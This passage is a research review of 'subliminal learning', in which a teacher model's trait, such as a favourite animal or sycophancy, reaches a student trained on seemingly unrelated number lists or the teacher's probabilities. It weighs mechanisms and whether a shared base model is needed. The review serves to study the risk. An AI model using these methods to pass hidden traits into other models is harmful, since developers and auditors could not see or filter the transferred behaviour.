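The mathematics is also nearly the same. Let v be the teacher's steering vector, and let H be a table of how sensitive the model's outputs are to its activity, instead of to its weights. If v is small, it changes the teacher's outputs by Hv. With the squared-error loss, training pushes the student's activity along HᵀHv, and the inner product of this push with v is

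v · (HᵀHv) = |Hv|²

This quantity is a square, so it can't be negative. The gradient argument can therefore cover a prompted teacher whose weights never changed, as long as the prompt acts like a small steering vector. The experiments that removed and added the teacher vector suggest that it roughly does.

Blank and colleagues also found that, compared with ordinary lists, the cat-loving teacher's lists pushed the student's activity slightly but consistently towards the teacher vector. This resembles the weak, lasting agreement between gradients that Kitkana and Arora found in the digit classifier.

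The formula describes only the push on the student's activity while it predicts numbers. Training still has to change the student's weights to produce this shift, and the shift has to appear when someone asks about animals. The formula doesn't guarantee either, so the evidence for both has to come from experiments.

For a student built on another model, let G be its own table of sensitivities and w its own cat vector. The teacher's trait then pushes the student towards liking cats only if

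(Gw) · (Hv)

is positive. If the models are the same, this is the square again. In the example with the number 7, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the matching student and −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for the other. Unlike the inner product of two weight changes, this quantity makes sense for models with different architectures, provided that they use the same tokens for numbers. The loss test with Qwen and OLMo is an attempt to estimate it, although that test also picks up differences between the models that existed before either had a trait.

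### The dispute over LoRA and optimizers

Blank and colleagues concluded that language models acquire traits this way only when trained with LoRA and an optimizer like Adam. This would count against the gradient argument, because its theorem describes plain gradient descent on all of a model's weights, and that kind of training transferred no traits in their experiments.

They attribute the failure of plain gradient descent to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate each step and drown out the weak push towards the teacher vector. When the researchers froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size, the trait transferred. It did not help to use a learning rate that brought plain gradient descent to about the same final loss as Adam.

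Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agree about LoRA but disagree about the optimizer. In their experiments with Qwen, plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam. The rank of the LoRA weights, which limits how complex the change to the model can be, made a large difference. Students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat in 10.7% of their answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% before training. Training all the weights produced no transfer.

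Later experiments contradict both restrictions. The table shows whether traits transferred within the same base model when researchers changed the usual recipe of LoRA with Adam.

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | LoRA, plain gradient descent | All weights, Adam | All weights, plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Mainly a prompt | No | No | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | No | Not reported |
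| *Subliminal Steering* | Steering vector | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes, but weaker |

The learning rate explains some of the disagreement. For Qwen, Morgulis and Hewitt used a rate of 0.3 with plain gradient descent and 0.0002 with Adam. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that the best rate for plain gradient descent with LoRA was several hundred times the best rate for Adam. A researcher who tried plain gradient descent only at rates typical for Adam would probably see no transfer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Blank and colleagues also tried Nief and colleagues' settings and still found no transfer.

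Tang and colleagues' result from training all weights matters most for the gradient argument, since it shows transfer under the kind of training the theorem describes. However, the student took many large steps instead of one small one, and the model was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. Strong transfer also damaged the students' general ability to predict text, raising their loss by roughly 1 to 4. An increase of 1 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about 37% of its earlier value. The damage alone doesn't explain the transfer, because training with Adam could do at least as much damage without passing on the trait.

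The amount of data matters too. According to Tang and colleagues, Feng found that training all the weights on 10,000 examples did not transfer the trait at any learning rate, but that training on far more data did. LoRA is therefore better described as making transfer easier than as causing it. This fits the steering-vector explanation, since a low rank restricts the student to simple changes, such as adding one direction to its activity. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the largest single component of the LoRA weights was enough to reproduce most of the preference.

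Their experiments with system prompts are harder to fit with a fixed vector. They fine-tuned one Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. After training, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt but in 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere else did not. These students had apparently learned to add the direction only after a familiar cue.

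The direction seems to be more general than the cue. When Nief and colleagues copied some of a student's activity into the original model, the preference appeared even with a different system prompt. Transfer also doesn't always require a fixed cue. Tang and colleagues trained their Pythia students on plain text, with no system prompt or chat markers, and the students still acquired the teacher's preference.

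These experiments on training methods and prompts can't explain why the base model matters, because the teacher and student always shared one. But they show that a test can easily miss a trait. A student with a different base model might seem to have learned nothing because the learning rate was too low, or because researchers tested it with a different system prompt than the one used in training.

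## What in the data carries the trait, and which models can read it

A preference for cats can pass through number lists only if the teacher and student link cats with numbers in similar ways. Copies of the same model do this automatically. Whether two different models do depends on how the links arose. A model may connect cats with the number 9 because people say cats have nine lives, and any model trained on enough English text could learn this. But a model may also connect cats with 23 only because of the weights it happened to end up with, and a separately trained model would probably connect 23 with something else.

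Whether the teacher and student need a shared base model therefore depends on which kind of link carries the trait. Researchers have looked for what carries it in particular numbers, in particular positions within the lists, and in how often each number occurs.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that some numbers are entangled with some animals, meaning that raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of the other. They found this connection between "owl" and "087" in Qwen2.5-7B. On their account, a prompt about owls makes the teacher write 087 slightly more often, and training on the teacher's lists then raises the student's probability of both 087 and "owl".

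Zur and colleagues attribute entanglement to a language model having far more tokens than units in its last hidden layer. With tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand units, the tokens' output weights can't all be at right angles to one another. If the weights for "owl" and "087" point partly in the same direction, hidden activity that raises one token's score tends to raise the other's.

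They tested the idea without training a student. They told Qwen that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal and found the number it was most likely to answer with, although "owl" was far more likely than any number. They then told an ordinary Qwen that it loved that number and asked for its favourite animal. With 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1%, making it one of the five most likely answers. With 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the lists that the teachers in the *Nature* study had written.

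Entanglement is probably not the whole explanation, though. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, which left much of the effect in place. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues made the teacher always write its most likely token. Hadley and Gultepe summarise the results as showing that transfer requires neither random sampling nor the shortage of space in the output layer.

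The shortage may also matter less than it seems. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a large vocabulary doesn't have to produce strong overlaps. Another noted that the experiments had not directly measured the overlap between "owl" and "087".

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured such overlaps for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they correlated at 0.19 with how likely the model was to name the animal when told that it loved the number. In the 70-billion-weight version, the figure was only 0.11. Two small Qwen3 models split numbers into digits, so they have no single token for 087, and Velmurugan found no positive association between animals and whole numbers in these models. Because these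 experiments used prompts and trained no students, they limit the explanation but don't settle how transfer works.

Entanglement could depend on where training happened to place the weights for 087, in which case another model won't share it. But one LessWrong commenter suggested that some entanglement could come from text that many models were trained on. The commenter had seen ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all connect owls with 121, the number from *Birds of America*, although the effect was not very strong.

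### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues propose that certain positions in the lists carry the trait. Suppose cat-loving, dog-loving and owl-loving teachers continue the same list, one digit at a time. All three write a 4 and then a 1, but the cat-loving teacher finishes the number with a 7 and the other two with a 2. The 7 is a divergence token, a token that a teacher with a different preference would not have written at that point. Only about 5% to 18% of the tokens are divergence tokens.

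Schrodi and colleagues then changed which tokens counted towards the student's loss. The preference still transferred when only the divergence tokens counted, but there was little or no transfer when only the other tokens did, although they made up most of the data. The researchers used the teachers with other preferences only to identify the divergence positions, and never trained the student on those teachers' lists.

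This is strong evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why a model that learns to write a 7 would start to like cats. A student built on any base model could learn to write the 7, but it would come to like cats only if its own weights connected writing the 7 with liking cats.

Another experiment by Schrodi and colleagues suggests that different models often don't share the same connections. When they mixed lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference, transfer usually became much weaker. If both teachers had expressed the preference through connections that the two models shared, their lists should have reinforced each other. However, rewording the prompts also suppressed most of the transfer, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Because the effect is so fragile, mixing the lists could have weakened it for some other reason.

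Schrodi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for transfer. This resembles the digit classifier, in which the student had to change its early weights but could keep its output layer frozen.

### The frequencies of the numbers

How much a divergence token matters depends on its context, since a 7 that is revealing in one list may be ordinary in another. A simpler possibility is that the trait is carried by how often the teacher writes each number, regardless of context. Nief and colleagues describe the preference as entangled with the teacher's distribution of digits, so that a student learning to match the distribution also acquires the preference.

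Tang and colleagues tested whether number frequencies alone could carry a preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 continuations. They then took lists from the original model, which had no added preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists favoured the same numbers as the teacher, but each number was independent of the prompt and of the numbers before it.

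In three versions of Pythia-160M, and for four animals, these random lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real lists. In four OLMo models with a billion weights, they produced only 5% to 36% as much transfer of a preference for elephants.

Transfer also depends on which numbers are frequent. Tang and colleagues reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, so that 417 might receive the frequency of 832. The distribution was as uneven as before, but in five of six comparisons transfer fell almost to the control's level.

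The Pythia percentages probably overstate how much of the original signal lies in the frequencies. At the end of pretraining, the dog-loving Pythia-160M teachers wrote little more than one number per continuation, while the random lists contained about ten. Students trained on the random lists therefore saw many more numbers drawn from the teacher's frequencies. When Tang and colleagues cut the random lists to one number each, the share of transfer that remained fell from 62% to 29%.

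Earlier tests in larger models gave a very different result. The *Nature* study, using GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues, using Qwen and Gemma, shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses. This left the frequency of every number unchanged but sharply reduced transfer. Both studies concluded that most of the signal lay in the sequences rather than in specific numbers.

When a teacher writes only one number, the order of its numbers can't carry any information, which may partly explain why frequencies matter more in Pythia. But the strongest OLMo teachers also mostly wrote one number at a time, and their frequencies carried much less of the preference. In OLMo, the signal may depend more on how the teacher's number relates to those in the prompt. The earlier tests also used models trained to follow instructions, unlike the Pythia and OLMo models, so several differences could explain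 the contrast.

An unrelated model may not pick up a trait even when the data carries it in how often numbers appear, rather than in subtle patterns in their sequence. Any model can learn that 417 is common in a set of lists, but the student will come to like dogs only if its own weights connect 417 with dogs, and few models may share that link. Tang and colleagues tested the random lists on students made from different checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and the share of transfer that remained depended mainly on the teacher's checkpoint. However, these checkpoints all came from one pretraining run, so they may have had many links in common.

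### Accidents of the weights

The best evidence that accidental links can carry a trait comes from two experiments. Hadley and Gultepe created extra accidental links by adding random noise to a model, while Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, looked for links that already existed.

The noise that Hadley and Gultepe added to the models' weights strengthened transfer when the teacher and student shared it. Its standard deviation was 10% of the weights' standard deviation in each part of Gemma and 15% in Llama, about as much as the models could take and still follow the instructions for writing lists. The links it added could not have come from text about animals or numbers.

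Hadley and Gultepe suggest that accidental links also explain why shuffling the numbers has a large effect. If the links have no meaning, a small change to the lists may not produce a similar preference. Likewise, prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar lists, even though the animals are alike.

They tried only one form of the experiment, and they accept that it doesn't prove that accidental links drive transfer in ordinary models. The noise might also have increased transfer by making the model's preferences easier to change. They compared each student with the noisy model before training, which rules out a direct effect of the noise on the model's favourite animal but doesn't rule out this explanation. Giving the teacher and student different noise would be a useful check, because the increase should disappear if shared accidental links caused it.

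Long and Paulo built their training data without a teacher. They took about 20,000 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in the replies with whole numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. Training Llama-3.2-1B on these replies hardly changed how often it named the elephant as its favourite animal. They then estimated how much learning each number in the replies would push the model towards answering "elephant" instead of another animal. The estimate is an inner product of two gradients, one from the number and one from the answer, much like the quantity Kitkana and Arora measured in the digit classifier.

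Finally, they trained new copies of Llama on the same replies but left some of the numbers out of the loss. When they left out the 27% that pushed hardest against elephants, the model named the elephant in 80% of its answers, up from 17% before any training. Leaving out the 27% that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced the rate to about zero, and leaving out a random 27% made little difference. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely worked for polar bears.

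The original numbers were random, so they contained no information about elephants. The connection must therefore come from Llama's own weights, together with the researchers' choice of which numbers to leave out. It also involves a large share of the numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated push and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily across the ranking, from 1% to 50%. Ordinary random lists probably have little effect because the pushes in different directions roughly cancel out. A teacher's preference could make some numbers a little more common in certain contexts, so that the pushes no longer cancel out.

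Long and Paulo report that the most effective numbers differ between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or order of training text. This is the most direct evidence that links between numbers and animals are specific to a model, because such models share an architecture and learn from the same text. It also suggests why sharing an architecture and training text isn't enough for strong transfer.

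The links can even change within one model. Long and Paulo normally calculated the pushes after training Llama once on all the random numbers. When they used the original Llama instead, leaving out the numbers that pushed against elephants raised the rate only to 25–28%. They describe the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. Different models could also share some effective numbers, so lists from one model might still have a weak effect on another.

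### Similarities between words

Madl found a carrier that separately trained models do share. This carrier explains how, in the Pythia-410M experiment, a preference for one word could also reach a student built on a separately trained Pythia model, even though that word never counted towards the loss. In the student that shared the teacher's base model, the word's probability rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%.

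The preference passed through words whose output weights were similar to those of the favoured word. For "seven", these neighbours were other number words, such as "eight" and "six", and for "owl" they included "eagle". A teacher that favours "seven" also gives higher probabilities to its neighbours. When the student learns to match these probabilities, its hidden activity shifts in a direction that also raises the score for "seven".

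Madl interrupted this process in several ways, with the following results in Pythia-410M.

| Change | Student's probability for the favoured word |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| Leave the 5 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.33 |
| Leave out the 20 nearest | 0.21 |
| Leave out the 100 nearest | 0.03 |
| Leave out equally common words chosen at random | About 0.5 |
| Remove the overlap between the word's output weights and its neighbours' | Below 0.001 |
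| Remove the same number of random directions from its output weights | About 0.5 |

The neighbours can also produce a preference without a biased teacher. When Madl trained a student to give the neighbours higher probabilities, the probability of the target word rose to as much as 13%. Raising the probabilities of other, equally common words had no such effect.

These similarities arise whatever weights a model starts with, probably because "seven" and "eight" appear in similar sentences in almost any large collection of text. Madl compared each word's 40 nearest neighbours in Pythia-410M with those in its separately trained counterpart, and on average about 32 of the 40 were the same. The overlap was about as large with RedPajama-3B, a model from a different developer. A student built on that model also picked up the preference.

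This probably doesn't explain how a preference for cats passes through number lists. Someone who noticed that a teacher had become more likely to write "eagle" and other bird names might guess that it preferred owls, and Madl acknowledges that people can sometimes recognise a trait from such neighbours. But a list of numbers contains no animal names, so the preference has to pass from animals to numbers and back, and different models are much less likely to relate the two in the same way.

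Madl also tested number lists, but the trait was a favourite digit, and 36 of that digit's 40 nearest neighbours were also numbers. The digit's probability in ordinary text rose from about 0.015% to 1.7%, and removing the overlap in the output weights reduced it to zero. Similarities between words can therefore contribute to transfer through number lists, at least when the trait is itself a number. Madl suggests that divergence tokens may matter more than these similarities.

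A more complex trait was transferred in a different way. Madl trained a Gemma teacher to be sycophantic, in this case by agreeing with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities in reply to other claims, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" left out of the loss. To avoid counting a general habit of saying yes, Madl measured how much more the student's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. By this measure, the student acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy.

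Leaving out the neighbours of the agreement words reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the preference for a single word. Madl then combined parts of the student with parts of the original model. The student's hidden layers kept the behaviour with the original output layer, but the student's output layer had almost no effect with the original hidden layers. The two traits differ in that the word preference depends on similarities between particular words, while sycophancy mostly does not. The layer swap alone would not show this difference, because a word preference also needs changes in the hidden layers.

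Transferring sycophancy might therefore depend more on a shared base model than transferring a preference for a word does, since hidden layers vary more between training runs than the relations between words do. These experiments don't test this, because the sycophantic teacher and its student were built on the same model. The training prompts also contained factual claims, so the data was much more closely related to sycophancy than number lists are to cats.

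## Whether transfer between separately trained models is absent or only weak

Preferences can pass between separately trained models, but usually only weakly. The main evidence comes from experiments that Tang and colleagues published in October 2026. Most earlier tests paired models that differ in almost every way, such as Qwen and OLMo. Tang and colleagues tried to change one thing at a time: the random starting weights, the order of the pretraining text, the text itself, the model's size, and its architecture. They found some transfer in every case.

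### A test that can detect small effects

Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M and its variants, which were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. These models can only continue text, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 of these continuations.

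The researchers tested the student by giving it 50 new sentence openings and recording the probability it assigned to the animal's name. This can reveal a change of a fraction of a percentage point, which counting how often the name appears in a few hundred written answers would easily miss.

For each pair of models, they usually made ten teachers and trained one student of each teacher with each of 30 to 56 combinations of training settings. For every combination, they also trained a control student on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had not learned to prefer any animal.

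A run counted as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair and animal. With 30 controls, a student no different from them would succeed about once in 31 tries. To see how many successes chance could produce, the researchers randomly shuffled the "control" labels among the students at each setting and counted the successes again, repeating this 20,000 times.

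The third column of the results table gives the success rate that chance would exceed only one time in 20. The last column gives the median gain over the matching control, in percentage points, among successful runs only.

| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Upper limit for chance | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 |
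| Same start, different data order | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, one billion weights** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different text | 37% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same text | 48% | 5.8% | 3.4 |
| Different start and text | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
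| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 |

In every row, the real number of successes was higher than in any of the 20,000 reshuffled versions. Transfer therefore requires neither a shared start nor a shared architecture. But the result doesn't hold for every animal in every row. When Pythia models shared only their data order, a preference for lions produced no more successes than chance might.

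A search over thousands of runs will always find some that succeed by chance. The test accounts for this because the reshuffled versions contain just as many runs. But the test shows only that some combinations of teacher and settings work. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the runs that failed. In one follow-up, Tang and colleagues took a pair of Pythia models with different starts and data orders and chose the six dog-loving teachers that had transferred best. Averaged over 56 training settings, their students gave "dog" a probability only 0.5 percentage points higher than the controls did. The biggest gain between models with different starts and data orders was 61 points, but 95% of the successful runs gained less than 10.

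The control students are also an imperfect comparison. They learned from a model with no fine-tuning, whereas every biased teacher had been fine-tuned, which changed its lists in other ways. A typical teacher with a preference for dogs wrote about two numbers per list, while the original model usually wrote ten or more. Students might have differed from the controls because of these other changes rather than the teacher's preference. However, when the researchers checked ten animals in the pairs where transfer was large enough to measure, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 points and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1. A general side effect of fine-tuning would probably not have raised only the probability of the teacher's favourite animal.

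The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training, up to 20 passes over the lists, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Few developers would accept that damage, so the largest gains are weak evidence of what would happen in normal practice. But the damage doesn't explain the transfer. Control students suffered similar damage without acquiring the preference, and transfer was already detectable after much shorter training. The OLMo students showed almost no damage and still learned from teachers built on other models.

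### How much a shared start helps

The effect of shared starting weights differs between the two model families. In Pythia, a shared start clearly helps. Across all runs with a preference for dogs, including the failures, pairs with the same start but different data orders gained about 7 points more than pairs with neither in common. Sharing only the data order made no clear difference. Its median in the table is slightly higher than the median for pairs that shared nothing (1.9 against 0.8) because the two rows contain different mixtures of animals. For dogs alone, the median was lower for pairs that shared only the data order (3.3) than for pairs that shared nothing (5.6).

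Even in Pythia, sharing starting weights helps much less than sharing the final pretrained weights. The average gain was about 38 points higher when teacher and student were the same pretrained model than when they shared only their starting weights.

This fits the theorem from the *Nature* study, which doesn't cover two Pythia models trained on the same text in different orders, because their weights already differ when fine-tuning begins. The theorem doesn't guarantee any of the transfer between different models in the table.

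In OLMo, a shared start made no detectable difference on its own. Pairs made from the same model gained 8 to 9 points more than mismatched pairs, but the three kinds of mismatched pair did about equally well. Pairs with the same start and different text did slightly worse than pairs with different starts and the same text, although the gap could easily be chance.

One possible reason for the contrast is that the Pythia models with a shared start were all trained on the Pile, only in different orders, while the OLMo models with a shared start were trained on different collections of text. A shared start may help only if the later training is similar enough for the models to stay alike. Researchers could test this with OLMo models that have the same start and text but different data orders, or with number-list experiments on Pythia models that have the same start but different text. The OLMo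 experiments were also smaller, with one preference (for elephants) and three collections of text, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

Results from the two families suggest that transfer doesn't require a shared random initialization and that sharing one doesn't reliably help, but that sharing a finished model helps a great deal in both.

The exception that Hadley and Gultepe allowed in their argument for a shared start seems to apply here, at least slightly. Models with different starts must have developed some of the same links between numbers and animals, most likely from their training text. They probably share few of these links, since Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ even between models trained with the same recipe.

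### Mislabelled models and an imperfect copy

Mislabelled PolyPythia models nearly spoiled the Pythia comparison. Three of them were supposed to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. Their transfer results looked odd, so Tang and colleagues examined the saved checkpoints. The weights differed from the original's at step 0, but by step 1 they were exact copies of the original's starting weights, as if someone had reset them.

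The researchers confirmed this using spare rows in Pythia's vocabulary table, which match no token in the text. Training shrinks these rows but otherwise leaves them unchanged, so they preserve a record of the starting weights. In all three models, the spare rows pointed in the same direction at the end of training as at step 1.

Without this check, the experiment would have counted models that shared a start as having different starts. The "different start, same data order" row of the table depends on the two models that Tang and colleagues retrained.

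The mislabelled models had the same starting weights and data order as the original. The only known difference in training was that the optimizer had kept a trace of the first gradient from before the reset. Yet by the end of pretraining, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the text in a different order, and transfer between them and the original was much weaker than transfer within one model.

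An attempt to recreate Pythia-160M had a similar result. The researchers used the same starting weights, data order and version of the training software, but eight processors instead of 32, which slightly changes how the computer rounds and adds numbers. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders. Tiny differences early in pretraining can evidently grow until two models trained with the same recipe no longer count as the same base model for trait transfer. "The same base model" should therefore mean the same saved file of weights, not the same recipe.

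### Training on the teacher's full probabilities

Tang and colleagues also trained students on soft labels. They made the teachers for this experiment by fine-tuning models on about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how popular an animal was. They gave each student the first 64 tokens of a document from the Pile, had it generate a continuation, and trained it to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position. For control students, the teacher was fine-tuned on similar documents that mentioned no animals.

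With this method, preferences transferred easily between separately trained models. Among Pythia-160M variants, every student ended up with a stronger preference than its control, whether or not it shared the teacher's initial weights, data order or pretraining text. Students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

The researchers then tested 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. The models included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, a small OLMo model from AMD, and small Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs. All four failures paired a Pythia-160M student with a teacher that had at least a billion weights. In 13 pairs, the student learned more from the teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own.

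Soft labels give the student a much more direct route to the preference, so these results conflict less than they seem to with the evidence that a shared base model matters. The researchers removed continuations that mentioned animals, so the text that counted towards the loss almost never referred to bears. But the teacher's probabilities still covered the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear". If the teacher gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in all sorts of sentences, any student with the same vocabulary can learn this directly, which it can't do from number lists.

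To measure how much this route matters, the researchers excluded from the loss 43 tokens for the names of ten animals, in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When teacher and student were both built on Pythia-160M, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. When the student was built on Pythia-410M instead, almost no transfer remained.

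This suggests that most soft-label transfer between different models happens through the animal words themselves, and that the rest depends more on a shared base model, though the comparison involved only one pair of different models. The result also fits Madl's finding that a preference for a word can reach a separately trained Pythia model through words with similar output weights, since the ten animals were probably among one another's nearest neighbours. The 26 successes are therefore good evidence that developers can pass on a preference by training one model on another's probabilities, but weak evidence about transfer through number lists or other data with no visible connection to the trait.

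### Better teachers and better students

Swapping the teacher and student can greatly change how much transfers. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to a copy of itself, but it acquired little from any of them when it was the student. With number lists, OLMo models trained on the C4 text dataset were comparatively good teachers for models trained on two other datasets, and models trained on Dolma were good students.

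A single failed pair can therefore be misleading. If OLMo learns nothing from Qwen, for example, Qwen might still learn something from OLMo, and a different student might learn from the same Qwen lists.

A student built on a different base model can occasionally overtake one built on the teacher's. In 72 comparisons between Pythia models, Tang and colleagues kept the number lists fixed and changed only the student's base model. The student with the teacher's base model stayed ahead throughout training in 70 of them. The two exceptions involved a retrained copy of Pythia-160M that worked well as a teacher but poorly as a student. Students built on that copy learned the preference early and then lost most of it, while students built on two other models kept improving and passed them. In OLMo, students with the teacher's base model stayed ahead in all 15 comparisons.

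The researchers studied the two abilities separately by using checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They made a teacher and a student from each of 13 checkpoints in the second half of the run and trained every student on every teacher's number lists. Across these combinations, transfer was roughly the product of two numbers:

transfer ≈ (teacher checkpoint's ability to pass on a preference) × (student checkpoint's ability to acquire one)

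Suppose checkpoint A scores 0.8 as a teacher and 0.3 as a student, while checkpoint B scores 0.5 as a teacher and 0.9 as a student. If transfer is the product of the teacher's and student's scores, a teacher made from A produces a gain of 0.24 in a student made from A and 0.72 in a student made from B. A teacher made from B produces a gain of 0.15 in a student made from A. Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 behaved a little like A, in that its lists had a larger effect on students made from later checkpoints than on students made from the same one.

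With a small correction for how close together the two checkpoints were, this formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation within Pythia runs. It also worked well for three of the four OLMo runs.

The formula is incomplete for separately trained models. If only the two abilities mattered, a good teacher would do as well with a good student from another pretraining run as with an equally good student from its own. But students from the teacher's own run did better in nearly all the fixed-list comparisons, so something about the match between the two models must matter too. Checkpoints from one run probably match well enough that this third factor hardly varies.

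Both abilities grow during pretraining. In the number-list experiments, transfer between a teacher and student from the same checkpoint was weak early on, then rose sharply at a point that differed between models. The early teachers had already learned their animal preference almost perfectly, so a lack of preference in the teacher doesn't explain the weak transfer. Teacher and student started from identical weights at every checkpoint, so the theorem applied equally to every checkpoint, yet the amount of transfer depended heavily on what the models had already learned in pretraining.

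With soft labels, teachers could pass on a preference from about step 2,000 of 143,000 and students could acquire one from about step 4,000, both much earlier than with number lists. A teacher from step 2,000 influenced students from later checkpoints, but later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000, even though these teachers had stronger preferences. The number-list and soft-label experiments used different kinds of teacher as well as different training data, so the type of label may not explain the difference in timing.

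### Evidence from larger models

Weak transfer between models as small as Pythia-160M might not occur in larger ones. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported the best evidence that it does, from an experiment with models of seven and eight billion weights. After training, a Llama student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

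Feng and colleagues compared the Llama student only with Llama before training. They don't describe a control student trained on a million lists from an ordinary Qwen. Cats are a popular favourite animal, and long training on numbers might make Llama slightly more likely to name them for reasons unrelated to the teacher. This could explain some or all of the rise, though the rise appeared under several training settings. A control student, or a second teacher with a less common favourite, would help settle the question.

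Schrodi and colleagues had also found some transfer through number lists between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe these as "a few modest cases", which Schrodi and colleagues left for others to investigate systematically. These cases fit with the weaker transfer they usually saw from mixed Gemma and Qwen lists, if the models share only a few of their links between numbers and animals.

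The results from larger models thus support the same conclusion as those from Pythia and OLMo, but they come from only a few pairs. It is also unclear how far the Pythia results generalise, because the frequencies of Pythia's numbers alone can transmit much of the preference, and this signal appears weaker in some other models.

### Why earlier tests found little or nothing

Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer between Qwen and OLMo does not occur, while Tang and colleagues found it in every kind of pair they tried. But the two teams tested different things. Blank and colleagues tested whether the usual training recipe visibly changes a student's favourite animal. Tang and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of teacher and settings for each pair, and checked whether any of them produced more transfer than chance would.

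If transfer between different models is typically weak, that would explain both results. Blank and colleagues' tests would not have detected an average effect of half a point, like the one in Tang and colleagues' follow-up, because those tests had no control students and some rates moved by more than five points. Only 14% to 19% of runs succeeded when the Pythia models had different starting points or the two models differed in size or architecture, so a researcher who trained one student per pair would usually see no transfer.

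The amount of data probably matters too, since the Llama student received a hundred times as many lists as Blank and colleagues' students. Feng and colleagues found that new lists transfer a preference much better than repeated ones, even when teacher and student share a base model. Qwen students trained with high-rank LoRA on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes acquired less of the preference than similar students did from two passes over 25,800 different lists. With 500,000 lists, students acquired it strongly at every rank tested. A student with a different base model may need far more data before a weak signal shows up in its answers. Nobody has trained such students on a range of dataset sizes with matched controls, so it isn't known whether the effect would keep growing or level off at a few percent.

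The choice of models could also explain part of the difference. Tang and colleagues' Pythia models all share a tokenizer, and most were trained on the same text. Even their Pythia and OLMo models have similar tokenizers. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B have less in common, and their developers used different methods to train them to follow instructions. For some pairs like this, transfer may be so close to zero that no realistic amount of data would reveal it. The tests so far can't distinguish this from an effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

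Training on number lists typically shifts a trait by tens of percentage points when the models share a base model, and by a few points or less when they don't. Nature Asia's summary of the original study, which says transfer happens "mainly" between models with a shared base, therefore describes the evidence better than some other press reports, which say "only".

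## Whether a teacher from another model family is a safeguard

Nature Asia summarised the original finding as showing that traits mainly pass between copies of the same model. If that is right, developers could avoid most unwanted transfer by taking their training data from an unrelated model. A company building on Qwen, for example, could have Gemma write its training examples. The company would need to know where each model's weights came from, but not which trait to look for. A filter has to detect some sign of the trait, and a list of numbers may not contain one.

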